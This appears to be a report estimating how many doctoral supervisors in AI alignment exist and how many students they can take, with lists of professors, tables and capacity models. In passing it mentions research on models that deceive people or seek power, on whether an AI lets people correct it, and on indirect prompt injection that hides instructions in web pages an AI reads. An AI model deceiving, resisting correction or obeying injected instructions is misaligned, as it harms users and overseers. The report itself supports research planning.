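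Two of her postdocs have more direct safety experience. Silviu Pitis holds a fellowship in AI safety. In *Toryn Qwyllyn Klassen*, Klassen describes work on preventing the side effects of incomplete objectives, a problem Hadfield-Menell also studied in his Berkeley thesis. Klassen also runs Toronto's AI safety mailing list.

Zhijing Jin is a new professor who joined the department in July 2025, a year after completing her doctorate in Zurich and Tübingen on cause and effect in language processing. The Future of Life Institute lists her in its 2022 class, along with Krueger's student Anwar, so she became a supervisor three years after entering the programme.

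Her group, the Jinesis AI Lab, has grown quickly. By early 2026, it reported more than 50 active members and CA$8 million in grants since 2025, more than twice what Krueger raised for his Cambridge lab. Its funders include the British government's Alignment Project and Canada's AI safety institute. Its members include undergraduates, master's students and research assistants in many countries, so the membership figure doesn't show how many are doctoral students.

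Jin worries about catastrophic risks from superintelligent AI, but most of the papers her lab highlighted in early 2026 concern political bias, causal reasoning and harmful requests to current language models. One of her doctoral students, Rohan Subramani, works more directly on alignment, studying how to monitor a model's written reasoning. He also founded Aether, a research group with several full-time researchers. Jin is better counted as safety-adjacent until more of her students work on such topics.

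Duvenaud also recommends Tim Rudner, who was due to start at Toronto in autumn 2026 and would "probably" take many students. Rudner shares some of Duvenaud's interests, but it is unclear how much of his group's work will be on safety.

### Montreal: Yoshua Bengio and LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, already among the world's most prominent AI researchers, made a similar change on a larger scale. In 2023 he decided to devote the rest of his career to preventing catastrophic risks from AI, according to LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio*. In March 2025 he stepped down as scientific director of Mila and became its scientific adviser, which Mila (2025) said would give him more time for safety research and international governance.

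Some of that time went to LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded the same year. Bengio is its co-president and scientific director and remains a full professor. LawZero aims to build what he calls a Scientist AI, which would learn to understand the world and answer questions truthfully without pursuing goals of its own. Developers could use it to check the behaviour of AI agents.

LawZero's research is close enough to Bengio's own that a doctoral student could plausibly take a thesis topic from it, as Steinhardt's students could from Transluce. It could also give students access to full-time safety researchers. Duvenaud has advised LawZero since June 2025. LawZero cannot award degrees, so anyone who wants a doctorate under Bengio still has to earn it through his university.

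Mila still lists current students under Yoshua Bengio's name, but it is unclear whether he admits new ones. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so stepping down as Mila's director may have freed less of his time than it seems. Krueger is on leave for 2026, so applicants to Montreal cannot safely assume that either of its best-known alignment professors is available.

### Learning from a professor with another speciality

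Toronto's incomplete list of McIlraith's former students includes nine doctoral graduates, three of whom became professors. Six of the nine won awards or honourable mentions for their dissertations at the main conference on automated planning. A professor in a first post has no such record. The awards are for work on planning, though, so they are weak evidence of how well she would supervise a thesis on deceptive models.

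Established professors can also raise money from sources other than alignment funders. Duvenaud's university chair and renewed Canadian research chair brought CA$1.25 million between 2024 and 2026. Students in established professors' groups have other work to fall back on if an alignment project fails.

Gleave thought it could be sensible for a student to start by working on what the people nearby study, because they give the most detailed feedback on their own subject. The student must then move to something that matters for safety, which is hard under a supervisor who knows that area less well. Cohen had help from an institute full of people with similar concerns. Toronto has had a partial substitute in the Schwartz Reisman Institute, where the doctoral student Michael Zhang was a graduate fellow working on safety in 2023, according to U of T News' *Achieving alignment*.

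Much of this specialist help comes from people with less secure posts than the professors. Klassen and Pitis are postdocs, and Barez is a research fellow. If one of them leaves during a doctorate, the student still has a supervisor and an income but may lose the person who best understands the thesis.

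## How many alignment supervisors there are

The number of alignment supervisors depends on whether it includes professors who work mainly on something else but have supervised alignment students, as some at Oxford and Toronto have. 80,000 Hours includes such professors in its list of potential doctoral supervisors. A copy of the list from November 2025 has 59 records, of which 58 are people and one is a request for feedback.

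### The 58 names

The table sorts the 58 people by research area and separates alignment-focused professors from safety-adjacent ones, as of October 2026. To count as alignment-focused, a professor must also take doctoral students on the subject. The last column is for people who could not be classified because the list gives little more than a university and a research area.

| Area | People | Alignment-focused | Safety-adjacent | Not settled |
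|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and honest AI | 13 | Hadfield-Menell, Krueger, Russell, Steinhardt | He He | Blei, Bogunovic, Clark, Hashimoto, Klein, Krause, Raffel, Siebert |
| Interpretability | 11 | Grosse | Andreas, Bau, Wattenberg | Belilovsky, Belinkov, Fong, Ganguli, Geva, Holtzman, Pavlick |
| Human feedback | 7 | Bowman | Durrett | Artzi, Fekri, Iyyer, Kang, Veitch |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | 4 | none | Wellman | Dori-Hacohen, Lenaerts, McAllester |
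| Machine-learning security | 4 | none | Abate, Song | Tramèr, Yampolskiy |
| Multi-agent alignment | 2 | none | none | Conitzer, Kulveit |
| Other, or several areas | 17 | Bengio, Dragan, Fisac | Finn, Gal, Griffiths, Jin, McIlraith, Osborne, Tegmark, Torr | Galhotra, Lakkaraju, Levinstein, Li, Murfet, Tan |
| Total | 58 | 9 | 16 | 33 |

The areas don't reliably show who works on alignment. Russell, Hadfield-Menell and Krueger all appear under truthful and honest AI, which is a small part of their work. Open Philanthropy funded Bowman for human feedback and He He for truthful AI, and each appears under that subject, so some of the labels may come from a funder's categories.

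Most of the 33 unsettled names are probably safety-adjacent at best. David Blei, for example, is best known for Bayesian statistics and Dan Klein for natural language processing. The most likely exceptions are Roman Yampolskiy, who has long argued that people may be unable to control advanced AI, and Jan Kulveit, who leads an alignment research group in Prague. If both supervise doctoral students in alignment, the number of alignment-focused supervisors rises from nine to eleven. A looser standard would also count He He, whose group is the closest to alignment-focused of the 16 safety-adjacent ones, bringing the total to twelve.

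The evidence is also thin for some supervisors whose classification is settled. Jaime Fisac counts as alignment-focused because Dragan described him as running an alignment group. Michael Wellman is a member of Berkeley's centre, CHAI, which describes his research as market mechanisms and game theory. Dawn Song offered an alignment project in spring 2026 through SPAR, which pairs beginners with research mentors, but one project does not make alignment her group's main subject. According to SPAR's *Research Projects*, the project's aim was to find the internal signs that a model is about to deceive people or seek power, and stop it before it acts.

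The next table gives the position of the nine alignment-focused professors. The date is for the first faculty post anywhere.

| Professor | First faculty post | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Before 2019 | In post at Berkeley |
| Roger Grosse | Before 2019 | In post at Toronto, also works at Anthropic |
| Yoshua Bengio | Before 2019 | In post at Montreal, also runs LawZero |
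| Jacob Steinhardt | 2019 | In post at Berkeley, also runs Transluce |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2021 | In post at MIT |
| Jaime Fisac | Not settled | In post at Princeton |
| Anca Dragan | 2015 | On leave from Berkeley |
| Samuel Bowman | 2016 | On leave from NYU |
| David Krueger | 2021 | Left Cambridge; on leave from Montreal |

Six of the nine are in post, but Grosse, Bengio and Steinhardt have substantial jobs elsewhere.

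Five of the nine were already professors before 2019, but three of them, Bowman, Grosse and Bengio, did not then work mainly on alignment. Their later move into alignment added as many alignment-focused professors as the appointments of Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell and Krueger did.

None of the 16 safety-adjacent professors is known to be on leave. Jacob Andreas and Zhijing Jin took up their first posts in 2019 or later, and most of the others were established before then.

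In November 2025, 80,000 Hours still listed Greg Durrett under Texas, although he is now at NYU, and Krueger under Cambridge, 14 months after he left. It also listed Bowman under NYU, where he was formally employed but had taken no students for years. It listed Peter Clark under the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit that cannot award doctorates, and Sheila McIlraith under the Vector Institute, although she supervises students through the University of Toronto.

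### The Future of Life Institute's community

The Future of Life Institute lists 64 faculty members in its community of researchers concerned with existential safety, up from 34 in April 2024. All 34 are still on the list, which also still has Krueger at Cambridge. A list that only adds members will grow even if the number of available supervisors is falling.

Professors apply to join, and the institute invites applications from those "interested in free funding for grad students or postdocs" working on existential safety. The funding gives professors from other fields a reason to join and may bring them to the subject, but membership is weak evidence of what a group mainly does. The list also includes a lecturer at an observatory, a visiting professor of law, and Fazl Barez, a senior researcher at Oxford who is not a professor.

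Nineteen people appear on both lists, so the lists together cover 103 people. The 19 include every alignment-focused professor except Bengio, who is one of nine and appears only on the 80,000 Hours list. A student with little time could therefore start with the shared names, then check whether each person is admitting students.

The number of supervisors counted at a university can depend heavily on which list is used. At Carnegie Mellon, the Future of Life Institute lists four professors (Vincent Conitzer, Andrew Ilyas, Niloofar Mireshghallah and Aran Nayebi), while 80,000 Hours lists only Conitzer. The institute also lists Adrian Weller and Samuel Albanie at Cambridge, although Krueger's entry is a reason to check that they are still there.

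### People on neither list

David Duvenaud of Toronto is on neither list. Including him, there are ten known alignment-focused professors, seven of them in post. Recent appointments such as Stephen Casper at Harvard, Pavel Izmailov at NYU, Andreea Bobu at MIT and Shi Feng at George Washington are also missing.

Maksym Andriushchenko may be an eleventh supervisor. He finished his doctorate at EPFL in Switzerland in 2024 and now leads the AI Safety and Alignment group at two research institutes in Tübingen, Germany, according to the MATS page *Maksym Andriushchenko*. He is a principal investigator, and a university would have to award his students' degrees. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* has advertised doctoral positions in Tübingen on AI safety, alignment and secure autonomous agents, so students can evidently work on alignment there.

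Some new professors come from academic research fellowships, which let them run their own projects before they become faculty. Naomi Saphra became an assistant professor at Boston University on 1 July 2026, after three years at Harvard's Kempner Institute, as John (2026) reports in *Kempner Institute Celebrates Research Fellows Naomi Saphra and Alex Damian*. She studies how language models represent concepts, and she contributed to a recent project that used the structure of those representations to predict which kinds of problem a model would struggle with. This is interpretability research, and she counts as safety-adjacent.

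Alex Damian left the Kempner at the same time for a joint post in mathematics and computer science at MIT. He looks for mathematical principles that govern how AI systems learn, and is working on a simplified model of how language models change during training. This work could eventually help predict a model's behaviour, but so could much other machine-learning theory. He is better left out of the count unless he takes students on safety topics.

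Three more possible supervisors are at the University of Southern California, where Tang (2026) reports that Paria Rashidinejad, Mahdi Soltanolkotabi and Stephen Tu are working together on AI safety. Rashidinejad is one of the 18 doctoral graduates traced from Berkeley's centre. If her new post is a faculty one, five of the 18 are now professors, not four.

### Universities in Asia

The only Asian universities on either list are the Technion and Tel Aviv University, both in Israel. Neither list has anyone in China, Singapore, Japan, South Korea or India.

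This is hard to reconcile with where the research comes from. *AI safety*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, counts English-language articles on the subject from 2019 to 2024. Carnegie Mellon has the most, with 646. Tsinghua University in Beijing has 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences 494, both more than MIT, Stanford or Berkeley. China's annual output grew by 365 per cent over the period, compared with 66 per cent for the United States. In a second ranking, apparently of the most cited articles, Tsinghua is first and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore is ninth.

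Article counts are a rough guide to the number of supervisors because they include much work on present-day reliability. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) covers a narrower field, the safety of the most advanced models. It identifies 11 key research groups, which wrote a substantial share of the nearly 15 technical papers published each month. Some of the papers tested language models for power-seeking. If most of these groups are in universities, China could have about as many relevant supervisors as the ten alignment-focused professors counted so far. The count of groups is more than two years old, and Concordia AI has since announced a 2026 edition of the report in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

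The gap probably has more to do with who compiles the lists than with who can supervise. Both lists come from Western organisations that began with contacts in North America and Britain. The gap matters most to students who could study in Chinese or would rather stay in Asia, since the usual English-language lists will hardly help them.

### How wide the count should be

People disagree about whether safety-adjacent professors belong in the total. On the narrow view, only people who set out to prevent a catastrophe count. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, updated in December 2022, puts the number worldwide at about 400, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters were technical researchers. The estimate leaves out work that reduces catastrophic risk only indirectly. It also leaves out people still building their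 skills, which would exclude many doctoral students.

Even this estimate depends on how it counts academics. It combines three methods, which gave average figures of 196, 267 and 580 technical researchers. The highest figure came from the method that counted the relevant part of academics' ordinary research.

One reader objected that such a count leaves out researchers whose work is "technically indistinguishable" from that of the people it includes. The reader also thought the count would put off AI researchers who were starting to worry about catastrophic risk on their own.

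Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) similarly argue in *AI Safety for Everyone* that defining safety by existential risk excludes researchers who approach it from other directions, and makes people who doubt those risks resist safety measures in general. To find out what safety research covers, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work in November 2023 and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They screened 2,783 results and kept 383 papers whose stated motivation included a need for safe AI.

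The papers cover eight kinds of risk. The largest group concerns noise and outliers, meaning systems that fail on messy or unusual data. The smallest concerns undesirable behaviour, which includes whether an AI system will let people correct it, the subject of Hadfield-Menell's off-switch paper. The review shows that universities do a great deal of safety work, but that little of it concerns the central problems of alignment. The review probably understates alignment research, because it leaves out online forums and most papers that have not been peer reviewed.

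There is no agreed definition of AI safety by which to count supervisors. Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety* gives its own definition, which was refined by having colleagues use it to label articles. The Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that safety made up about 2 per cent of AI research even after growing 312 per cent between 2018 and 2023. The definition extends beyond existential risk, and Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that this wider usage had drawn both criticism and praise.

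The count depends most on whether it includes interpretability researchers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that interpretability was the largest branch of safety research at three leading machine-learning conferences. Apart from Grosse, the 80,000 Hours list has ten interpretability researchers, all of whom this report classes as safety-adjacent or unsettled. Counting them as alignment supervisors would raise that list's total from nine to 19.

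The real disagreement is about whether making today's systems safe helps with much more capable ones. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* puts this into a formula. Let C be the share of academic AI work that goes into making systems more capable, and O the part of it that overlaps with short-term safety. Let S be the share that goes directly into short-term safety, and L the part of short-term safety that carries over to long-term safety. The relevant share of academic work is then

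L × (C × O + S).

The whole estimate is multiplied by L, the degree to which methods for today's models carry over to long-term safety. If they mostly do, safety-adjacent professors are already doing useful alignment work. If long-term safety is a different kind of problem, L is close to zero and the enormous size of academic AI hardly matters, as the essay concedes. One commenter added that nobody would call animal welfare well staffed just because many academics study animals.

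The essay lists nine relevant academic contributions from about two decades, but rates two pieces of work from the small dedicated field in 2019 as more significant than any of them. The list did not come from a systematic search, so academics may have produced many more.

A wide count has a problem for prospective students even if L is high. The Stanford Center for AI Safety lists three directors and 19 affiliated faculty, including a psychiatrist and a specialist in infectious diseases. Of the 33 doctoral students it lists, one gives alignment as a research topic, and four work on navigation or positioning on the Moon. Many of the others study the safety of robots and aircraft, so a student who joined the centre to work on alignment would have few colleagues doing the same.

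Funding for alignment may be a better sign of a willing supervisor than the professor's field or membership of a community. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the first round of its Alignment Project, and funded 60. Many applicants may have adapted existing work to fit the grant, but the 60 successful ones passed expert review and now need people to do the research. They include mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists whom a prospective doctoral student would not find by looking for AI safety labs. The statisticians Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, who are on neither list, are among four Canadian researchers funded by the project, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where both are fellows.

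## How many students one professor can take

In North American computing departments, a professor has about four doctoral students on average and takes a new one roughly every eighteen months. A university with a single alignment supervisor can therefore go a year or more without an opening.

These averages come from the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, to which 141 of 226 departments and schools replied, eight of them Canadian. The association counted 19,052 doctoral students and 3,140 newly admitted ones in *Doctoral Programs*, and 4,791 tenured and tenure-track professors in *Faculty Demographics*. Some departments may have answered only part of the survey, so the ratios are approximate.

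### What limits the size of a group

Of the limits on student numbers, the professor's time is the one that money eases least. If six doctoral students each got as much individual time as Grosse gives people on short placements, meetings would take six to twelve hours a week, on top of reading drafts, teaching and applying for grants. Postdocs can take over some meetings, but most computing professors do not have one. The association counted 532 postdocs, about one for every nine professors. Two professors can also share a student, as they often do at Berkeley, but the student still takes up part of a place with each.

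Funding also limits how many students a professor can take. Many American doctoral students work as research assistants, whose pay usually comes from a professor's grants. According to the Computing Research Association, their median stipend is $39,050 in private computer science departments and $26,000 in public ones. Over five and a half years, one student's stipend comes to about $215,000 or $143,000, respectively. Stipends for six students come to about $234,000 or $156,000 a year. The full cost is higher, because grants often have to cover tuition and university overheads.

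A professor without a grant can still take students if the department employs them as teaching assistants, though the students then spend part of each week teaching. Departments themselves fund 99 per cent of teaching assistants, whereas outside money funds 59 per cent of research assistants.

In Britain the cost of a doctoral student depends heavily on where the student comes from. Four years at the stipend of Gal's forecasting student at Oxford would cost about $84,000 before fees, a third of what Elders received as a foreign student. Overseas fees probably explain much of the difference, so a British professor with a fixed grant can support more home students than foreign ones.

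Computing power affects what students can work on more than how many a professor can take. In Krueger's Cambridge lab, every extra student would have worsened the shortage of processors.

Professors also have to compete with their colleagues for student places. The average department in the survey admitted 22 new doctoral students for about 34 professors, so at least a third of the professors got none. Departments have to guess how many applicants will accept, too. They made 5,955 offers to get their 3,140 students, and a department that guesses wrong has either empty places or more students than it can pay for.

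Finally, a student who takes six years holds a place for two years longer than one who takes four. Dividing the number of enrolled doctoral students by the year's intake gives a rough average stay. In the departments that reported to the Computing Research Association in both years, this was 5.3 years for 2024 and 5.9 for 2025. The figure includes students who drop out, and it rises whenever admissions fall, as they did in 2025. About five and a half years is a reasonable assumption for American programmes.

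### From professors to places

Suppose a professor keeps a group of G students and each stays T years. On average G ÷ T students leave each year, and the professor can replace them. If a share s of the group works on alignment, the professor has (G ÷ T) × s alignment places a year. Supervision capacity is the total over all active professors:

capacity = sum of (G ÷ T) × s

If 40 active professors each had six students, who stayed 5.5 years on average, and half the places were for alignment, each professor would admit about 1.1 students a year. Together they would admit 40 × 6 ÷ 5.5 × 0.5 = 21.8, or about 22, new alignment students a year. About 120 alignment students would be enrolled at any one time.

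An intake of 1.1 students a year is close to Duvenaud's usual number and to what Bowman advertised. Russell took about 1.2 a year from 2019 to 2025, counting each shared student as half. But six students may be too many for some of the 40, since the survey average is four, though that average includes professors who have stopped doing much research.

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the example.

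| Input | Example | Lower-capacity value | Places a year | Higher-capacity value | Places a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active professors | 40 | 30 | 16 | 50 | 27 |
| Students per professor | 6 | 4 | 15 | 8 | 29 |
| Years each student stays | 5.5 | 6.5 | 18 | 4 | 30 |
| Share working on alignment | half | a quarter | 11 | three quarters | 33 |
| All four together | | | 5 | | 75 |

The share of students working on alignment changes the result most over these ranges, and it has the least evidence behind it of any input. Few groups report which of their students work on alignment, and even in Krueger's group, some students worked on other topics. The gain from shorter doctorates is overstated, because enrolment stays at 120 and each student gets less training.

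The figure of forty professors is also an assumption. The seven known alignment-focused professors in post and the 16 safety-adjacent ones on the 80,000 Hours list total only 23. If the seven have only alignment students and a third of the other groups' students work on alignment, the 23 professors have about 13 places a year, or nine if each group has four students. This estimate is probably too low for the whole world, because it leaves out every name that could not be classified and nearly all of Asia.

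These numbers are small compared with the rest of AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated from conference publications that at least 900 American professors could supervise AI doctorates in 2021. With groups of six students each, they could admit nearly 1,000 students a year. The 22 places in the example, not all of them American, would be about 2% of that.

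### When ten more professors go on leave

If ten of the 40 professors went on leave and stopped admitting students, capacity would fall from 22 places a year to 16. The actual drop would depend on which ten went on leave, because some professors take more students than others.

Suppose instead that ten of the 40 professors are alignment-focused and all their students work on alignment, while the other 30 are safety-adjacent and a third of their students do. The total is still 22, half from each group. Capacity falls to 18 if ten safety-adjacent professors leave, but to 11 if the ten alignment-focused professors do. The second case is closer to what has happened so far, since all the supervisors known to be on leave are alignment-focused.

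When a professor goes on leave, the group shrinks gradually, because the professor usually keeps the current students. A group of six that admits nobody loses about one student a year, so after four years it has one or two left. Bowman's group in data science emptied this way.

A short leave may reduce a professor's intake of students by less than these figures suggest. A professor who returns after a year has one or two vacancies and can fill them at once if there is funding and the department has places. Duvenaud's sixteen months away from Toronto may mostly have delayed admissions. After four years of leave, most of the people who would have applied have gone elsewhere, and the professor has to rebuild the group from nothing.

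### The lag before the first graduates

A new professor also starts with an empty group and can admit students faster than the formula allows. Admitting two a year for three years would fill a group of six, leaving few vacancies until the first students finished. When universities appoint many professors at once, there are therefore many places at first and then few for a while.

A new professor's first doctoral students graduate years after the professor starts. A professor who started in 2021 could admit a first student that autumn or, if the deadlines had passed, in 2022. A quick British doctorate would then end in 2025, and a five-year American one in 2026 or 2027. Casper's doctorate at MIT and Anwar's at Cambridge, both under professors who started in 2021, roughly fit this timing.

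The same delay appears across computing. Between 2024 and 2025 the number of new doctoral students fell by 12.8 per cent in departments that reported both years, while the number of doctorates awarded rose by 14.4 per cent. Most of the 2025 graduates had entered around 2020, and computer science admissions peaked in 2021. The Computing Research Association expects the recent fall to reduce the number of doctorates in the early 2030s. In alignment, too, the number of new graduates will reflect the appointments of 2021 only about now, and the full effect of today's leaves of absence only after 2030.

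The median department awards about 0.45 doctorates a year for each tenure-track professor, so a typical professor graduates one doctoral student every two years or so. About a third of the 2025 American graduates whose jobs are known went into academia, including as postdocs. At those rates, a professor trains one future academic about every seven years.

An older estimate, published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2015, is much lower, at 3.4 doctoral graduates over a typical computing professor's whole career, against 6.9 in engineering. At 0.45 graduates a year, a professor would pass 3.4 in less than eight years. The older estimate probably includes many professors at universities that award few or no computing doctorates, so it is a poor guide to the departments where alignment supervisors work.

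### Grants and training centres

A grant can add a student to a group or move an existing doctoral place to alignment. A million dollars would pay the median stipend for a whole doctorate for four or five research assistants at private American universities, or seven at public ones. Extra students help only while the professor has time for them. Moving a place to alignment takes no more of the professor's time, but someone who wanted to study another subject loses the place.

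Moving places could have a large effect because there are more safety-adjacent professors than alignment-focused ones. In the example with 30 safety-adjacent professors, raising the alignment share of their groups from a third to two thirds would add 11 places a year, as many as ten new alignment-focused professors with full groups would add. Once every year of the programme had filled, 60 more students would be working on alignment. Their stipends would cost $1.6 million to $2.3 million a year at the American medians, which is low by the standards of alignment funding. However, Gleave and colleagues point out that students in such groups may not learn which projects matter for safety.

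British training centres fund a whole cohort of students, who choose among a pool of supervisors. York has a centre for the safety of autonomous systems, and King's College London and Imperial College London have run one on safe and trusted AI. Students can learn from others in their year, and the centre does some of the teaching that supervisors would otherwise do, but each student still needs a supervisor.

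A centre's contribution to alignment depends on who its supervisors are. The University of Edinburgh lists 16 supervisors with interests in trustworthiness, ethics, safety, security and privacy. About half of them work mainly on computer security, privacy or cryptography, and none of the entries mentions alignment. The closest to alignment are probably Craig Innes, who studies the safety of computer-controlled physical systems, and Ram Ramamoorthy, who works on robots that adapt to unfamiliar conditions and work well with people. A student there could write a good thesis on robustness or verification but would have trouble finding a supervisor for one on deceptive models.

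If such a centre admitted 12 students a year and a quarter of them worked on alignment, it would add three alignment places a year, as many as three alignment-focused professors supply in the model. This assumes that the centre's supervisors had room for more students. If they were already full, the centre would be paying for students those supervisors would have taken anyway.

### Cuts in 2025 and 2026

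The 63 computer science departments that the association follows from year to year admitted 15 per cent fewer doctoral students in 2025 than in 2024. The fall extends beyond computing. Doctoral admissions at 55 research universities fell 15 per cent in a year, according to Association of American Universities figures reported by The College Fix. The universities' association called this a serious concern, though one expert quoted by the site thought it was "not yet a concern".

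A lack of applicants does not explain the fall in computing. International applications to the same group of departments rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025, and domestic applications also grew. Across the 55 universities, international applications have since fallen by 21 per cent, possibly in a later admissions round. A similar decline in computing would matter a great deal, because at least 64 per cent of new computer science doctoral students in 2025 came from abroad.

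Money is a likelier cause, although the evidence is indirect. According to the Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026), the American government funds a quarter of the country's doctoral students and nearly half of its postdocs. Students are especially exposed to cuts at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's computing research. IRIS (2026), which collects spending data from universities, found that students made up 58.3 per cent of the people working on NSF grants at its member universities in 2025, compared with 32.8 per cent on grants from the National Institutes of Health, the medical funder.

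Research spending had not yet fallen, however. The Computing Research Association found that the median department spent $10.0 million on research in 2025, up 16.1 per cent from the year before. Departments spend money they won earlier, but admitting a student commits them for the next five years, so they may cut admissions for fear of losing grants well before their spending drops. Teaching income is also falling, since the number of master's students dropped by about a quarter in 2025. Departments therefore have less tuition money and need fewer teaching assistants, which leaves them with less to offer a doctoral student whose professor has no grant.

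If all 40 professors in the example admitted 15 per cent fewer students, capacity would fall from 22 places a year to between 18 and 19, a smaller loss than if ten professors were on leave. Alignment groups may also do better than average, because private donors have paid for much of their work. Philanthropy supplied only 21 per cent of research money at American universities and nonprofit research organisations in 2024, but it supplies most of CHAI's money. Donors can pay stipends, but they cannot make departments create places or governments issue visas.

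### Do companies drain the faculty?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology found little support, in data on American computer science up to 2020, for the common explanation that AI teaching is in short supply because companies hire the professors away. Bowman and Dragan, who are both on leave at AI companies, do fit this explanation.

Between 11 and 18 per cent of departing professors left for industry each year from 2003 to 2020, with no clear upward trend. Most of the others retired or moved to another university. In a 2020 survey of 105 departments, 32 per cent had lost faculty to companies, but 38 per cent had hired from them. Another survey of 398 doctoral students in AI found that 71 per cent were at least somewhat interested in an academic research career.

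The center thought a shortage of posts was the more likely cause. From 2011 to 2020 the number of computing students roughly tripled, while the number of tenure-track professors grew by 27 per cent. Yet departments kept filling 70 to 80 per cent of their tenure-track openings within a year. If companies had been taking the candidates, that share should have dropped after they began investing heavily in AI around 2012. The center acknowledged that the rate can make hiring look healthier than it is, because two universities that hire from each other both record a filled opening while the total number of professors stays the same.

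Departments relied more on teaching staff, whose numbers roughly tripled over the same period. Across American higher education, full-time faculty outside the tenure system made up 41 per cent of the total in 2024–25, according to the National Education Association's *Faculty Pay After the Pandemic* (2026). Such staff help with large classes but seldom supervise doctorates, so hiring them adds little supervision capacity.

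Departures in 2025 followed much the same pattern. In the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, 20 of 267 departing faculty, or 7.5 per cent, took non-academic jobs, while 105 retired and 101 moved to other universities. The hiring figures fit the center's explanation less well. Departments filled 78 per cent of their openings for assistant professors, and when any post stayed empty, the usual reason was that candidates had declined the offer. Only 21 of 98 responses cited a lack of suitable people. The survey does not show where those who declined went, so companies may be hiring some future professors before a university employs them. Universities also had fewer tenure-track professors at every rank than in 2024, the first such fall since at least 2020.

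For alignment, the bigger weakness of departure figures is that they leave out people like Bowman and Dragan, who still hold their university posts. The center noted that some professors with company jobs spend only 10 to 20 per cent of their time on those jobs while others are away almost full-time, and that newer arrangements tended towards the second kind. It found no marked rise in professors switching to part-time work, but that figure would not necessarily include someone on full leave.

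Each departure also matters more in a small field. The 20 people who left for non-academic jobs in 2025 were well under 1 per cent of the faculty in the survey, while Bowman and Dragan make up a fifth of the known alignment-focused professors. Hiring by companies may therefore greatly reduce the supply of alignment supervisors while barely affecting the supply of computing teachers.

More posts would still help, since a university can seldom hire a permanent replacement while the professor on leave holds the post. But a vacancy does not guarantee a new alignment supervisor, as Krueger's departure from Cambridge showed.

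## Whether researchers returned from nonprofits and companies

Universities could also recruit supervisors from the companies and nonprofits that do alignment research, but so far very few people have made the move. The clearest case is Pavel Izmailov of NYU, who has kept his company job. Four hires from these organizations would add as many alignment-focused professors as the appointments of Steinhardt, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell plus Bowman's switch to alignment.

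### What counts as a return

Researchers count as having returned if they held their main job at a nonprofit or company and then took a university post in which they can supervise doctoral students. Internships, residencies and consulting do not count as a main job, since many people do them while still at a university.

A professor who comes back from leave, as Duvenaud did from Anthropic, restores supervision that the university had before. A doctoral graduate who goes straight into a faculty post adds a supervisor but never left academia. A company researcher with an adjunct or affiliate title can work with students, but a professor usually remains formally responsible for them. Seb Farquhar of Google DeepMind, for example, holds a research fellowship in Gal's group at Oxford.

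Most of the new supervisors with some outside experience are graduates of this kind. Casper did a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute before he joined Harvard, but he came from a doctorate at MIT. Andriushchenko, who leads a safety group in Tübingen, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the Center for AI Safety, according to MATS, but his profile does not list any of them as his main employer. Saphra and Damian went from fellowships at Harvard to their professorships. Hadfield-Menell and the postdoc Karthika Mohan, whose new posts CHAI announced in 2021, came straight from Berkeley.

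### The people who came back

Izmailov finished his doctorate at NYU in 2023, then worked at OpenAI, first on alignment and later on reasoning. *Keynote 6* (Izmailov, 2025), his biography for a conference workshop, describes him as an Anthropic researcher who would join NYU that autumn.

Izmailov had arranged his NYU job long before he started it. An older version of his website announced the job while he was still at OpenAI, and a third-party directory dates his move from OpenAI to Anthropic to May 2024. If that date is right, he agreed to join NYU at least sixteen months before he started. His time at companies was therefore closer to a long postdoc than to a career he gave up for a university.

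Izmailov had also moved away from alignment by the time he returned, having spent most of the previous year or more on other subjects. He lists contributions to OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, models known for reasoning and coding. NYU gained a professor who knows how companies build such models, which few academics do.

Sahar Abdelnabi's move from Microsoft, where she was a security researcher, is harder to classify. *Sahar Abdelnabi starts her position as new group leader*, an announcement from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, gives 1 October as her new group's start date. In *Sahar Abdelnabi*, she describes the post as a faculty position at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, with a second affiliation at the Max Planck institute. Both are research institutes, so a university has to award her students' degrees, as it does for Andriushchenko's.

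However, she is recruiting doctoral students, and so does much of what a returning professor would do. Her group works on safe and steerable AI agents, including systems in which several agents cooperate. In *Work with Sahar Abdelnabi*, Abdelnabi describes the group's focus as AI safety, security and alignment. Her best-known work is on security, where she and her colleagues identified indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system will read, such as a web page. She would count as alignment-focused by her own description of the group, but like Andriushchenko she is a borderline addition to the ten professors counted so far. She now uses her application form mostly for short projects and visits, so doctoral applicants probably have to apply another way.

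Jaime Fisac, who worked at Waymo before Princeton, also meets the definition, though Waymo is not an alignment employer. Steinhardt is a doubtful case because his job at OpenAI before Berkeley was a postdoc, which is a temporary training post.

All four moved within a few years of their doctorates. It is also fairly common outside alignment to work briefly at a company before a first professorship. In BAIR's 2026 showcase, the robotics researcher Haozhi Qi lists both a research job at Amazon and a faculty post at the University of Chicago as his next steps. None of the known cases involves a senior researcher who left a company or nonprofit for good to become a professor.

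### Former nonprofit staff

No one is known to have gone from a main job at a safety nonprofit to a professorship. Two web searches found no faculty appointments among former staff of Redwood Research, METR and the Alignment Research Center, or among former safety staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These searches are a weak test, because they missed Izmailov, who works at Anthropic and came up only in a search for his name. Neither search covered former staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for AI Safety, Apollo Research or FAR.AI, so some of them may have become professors.

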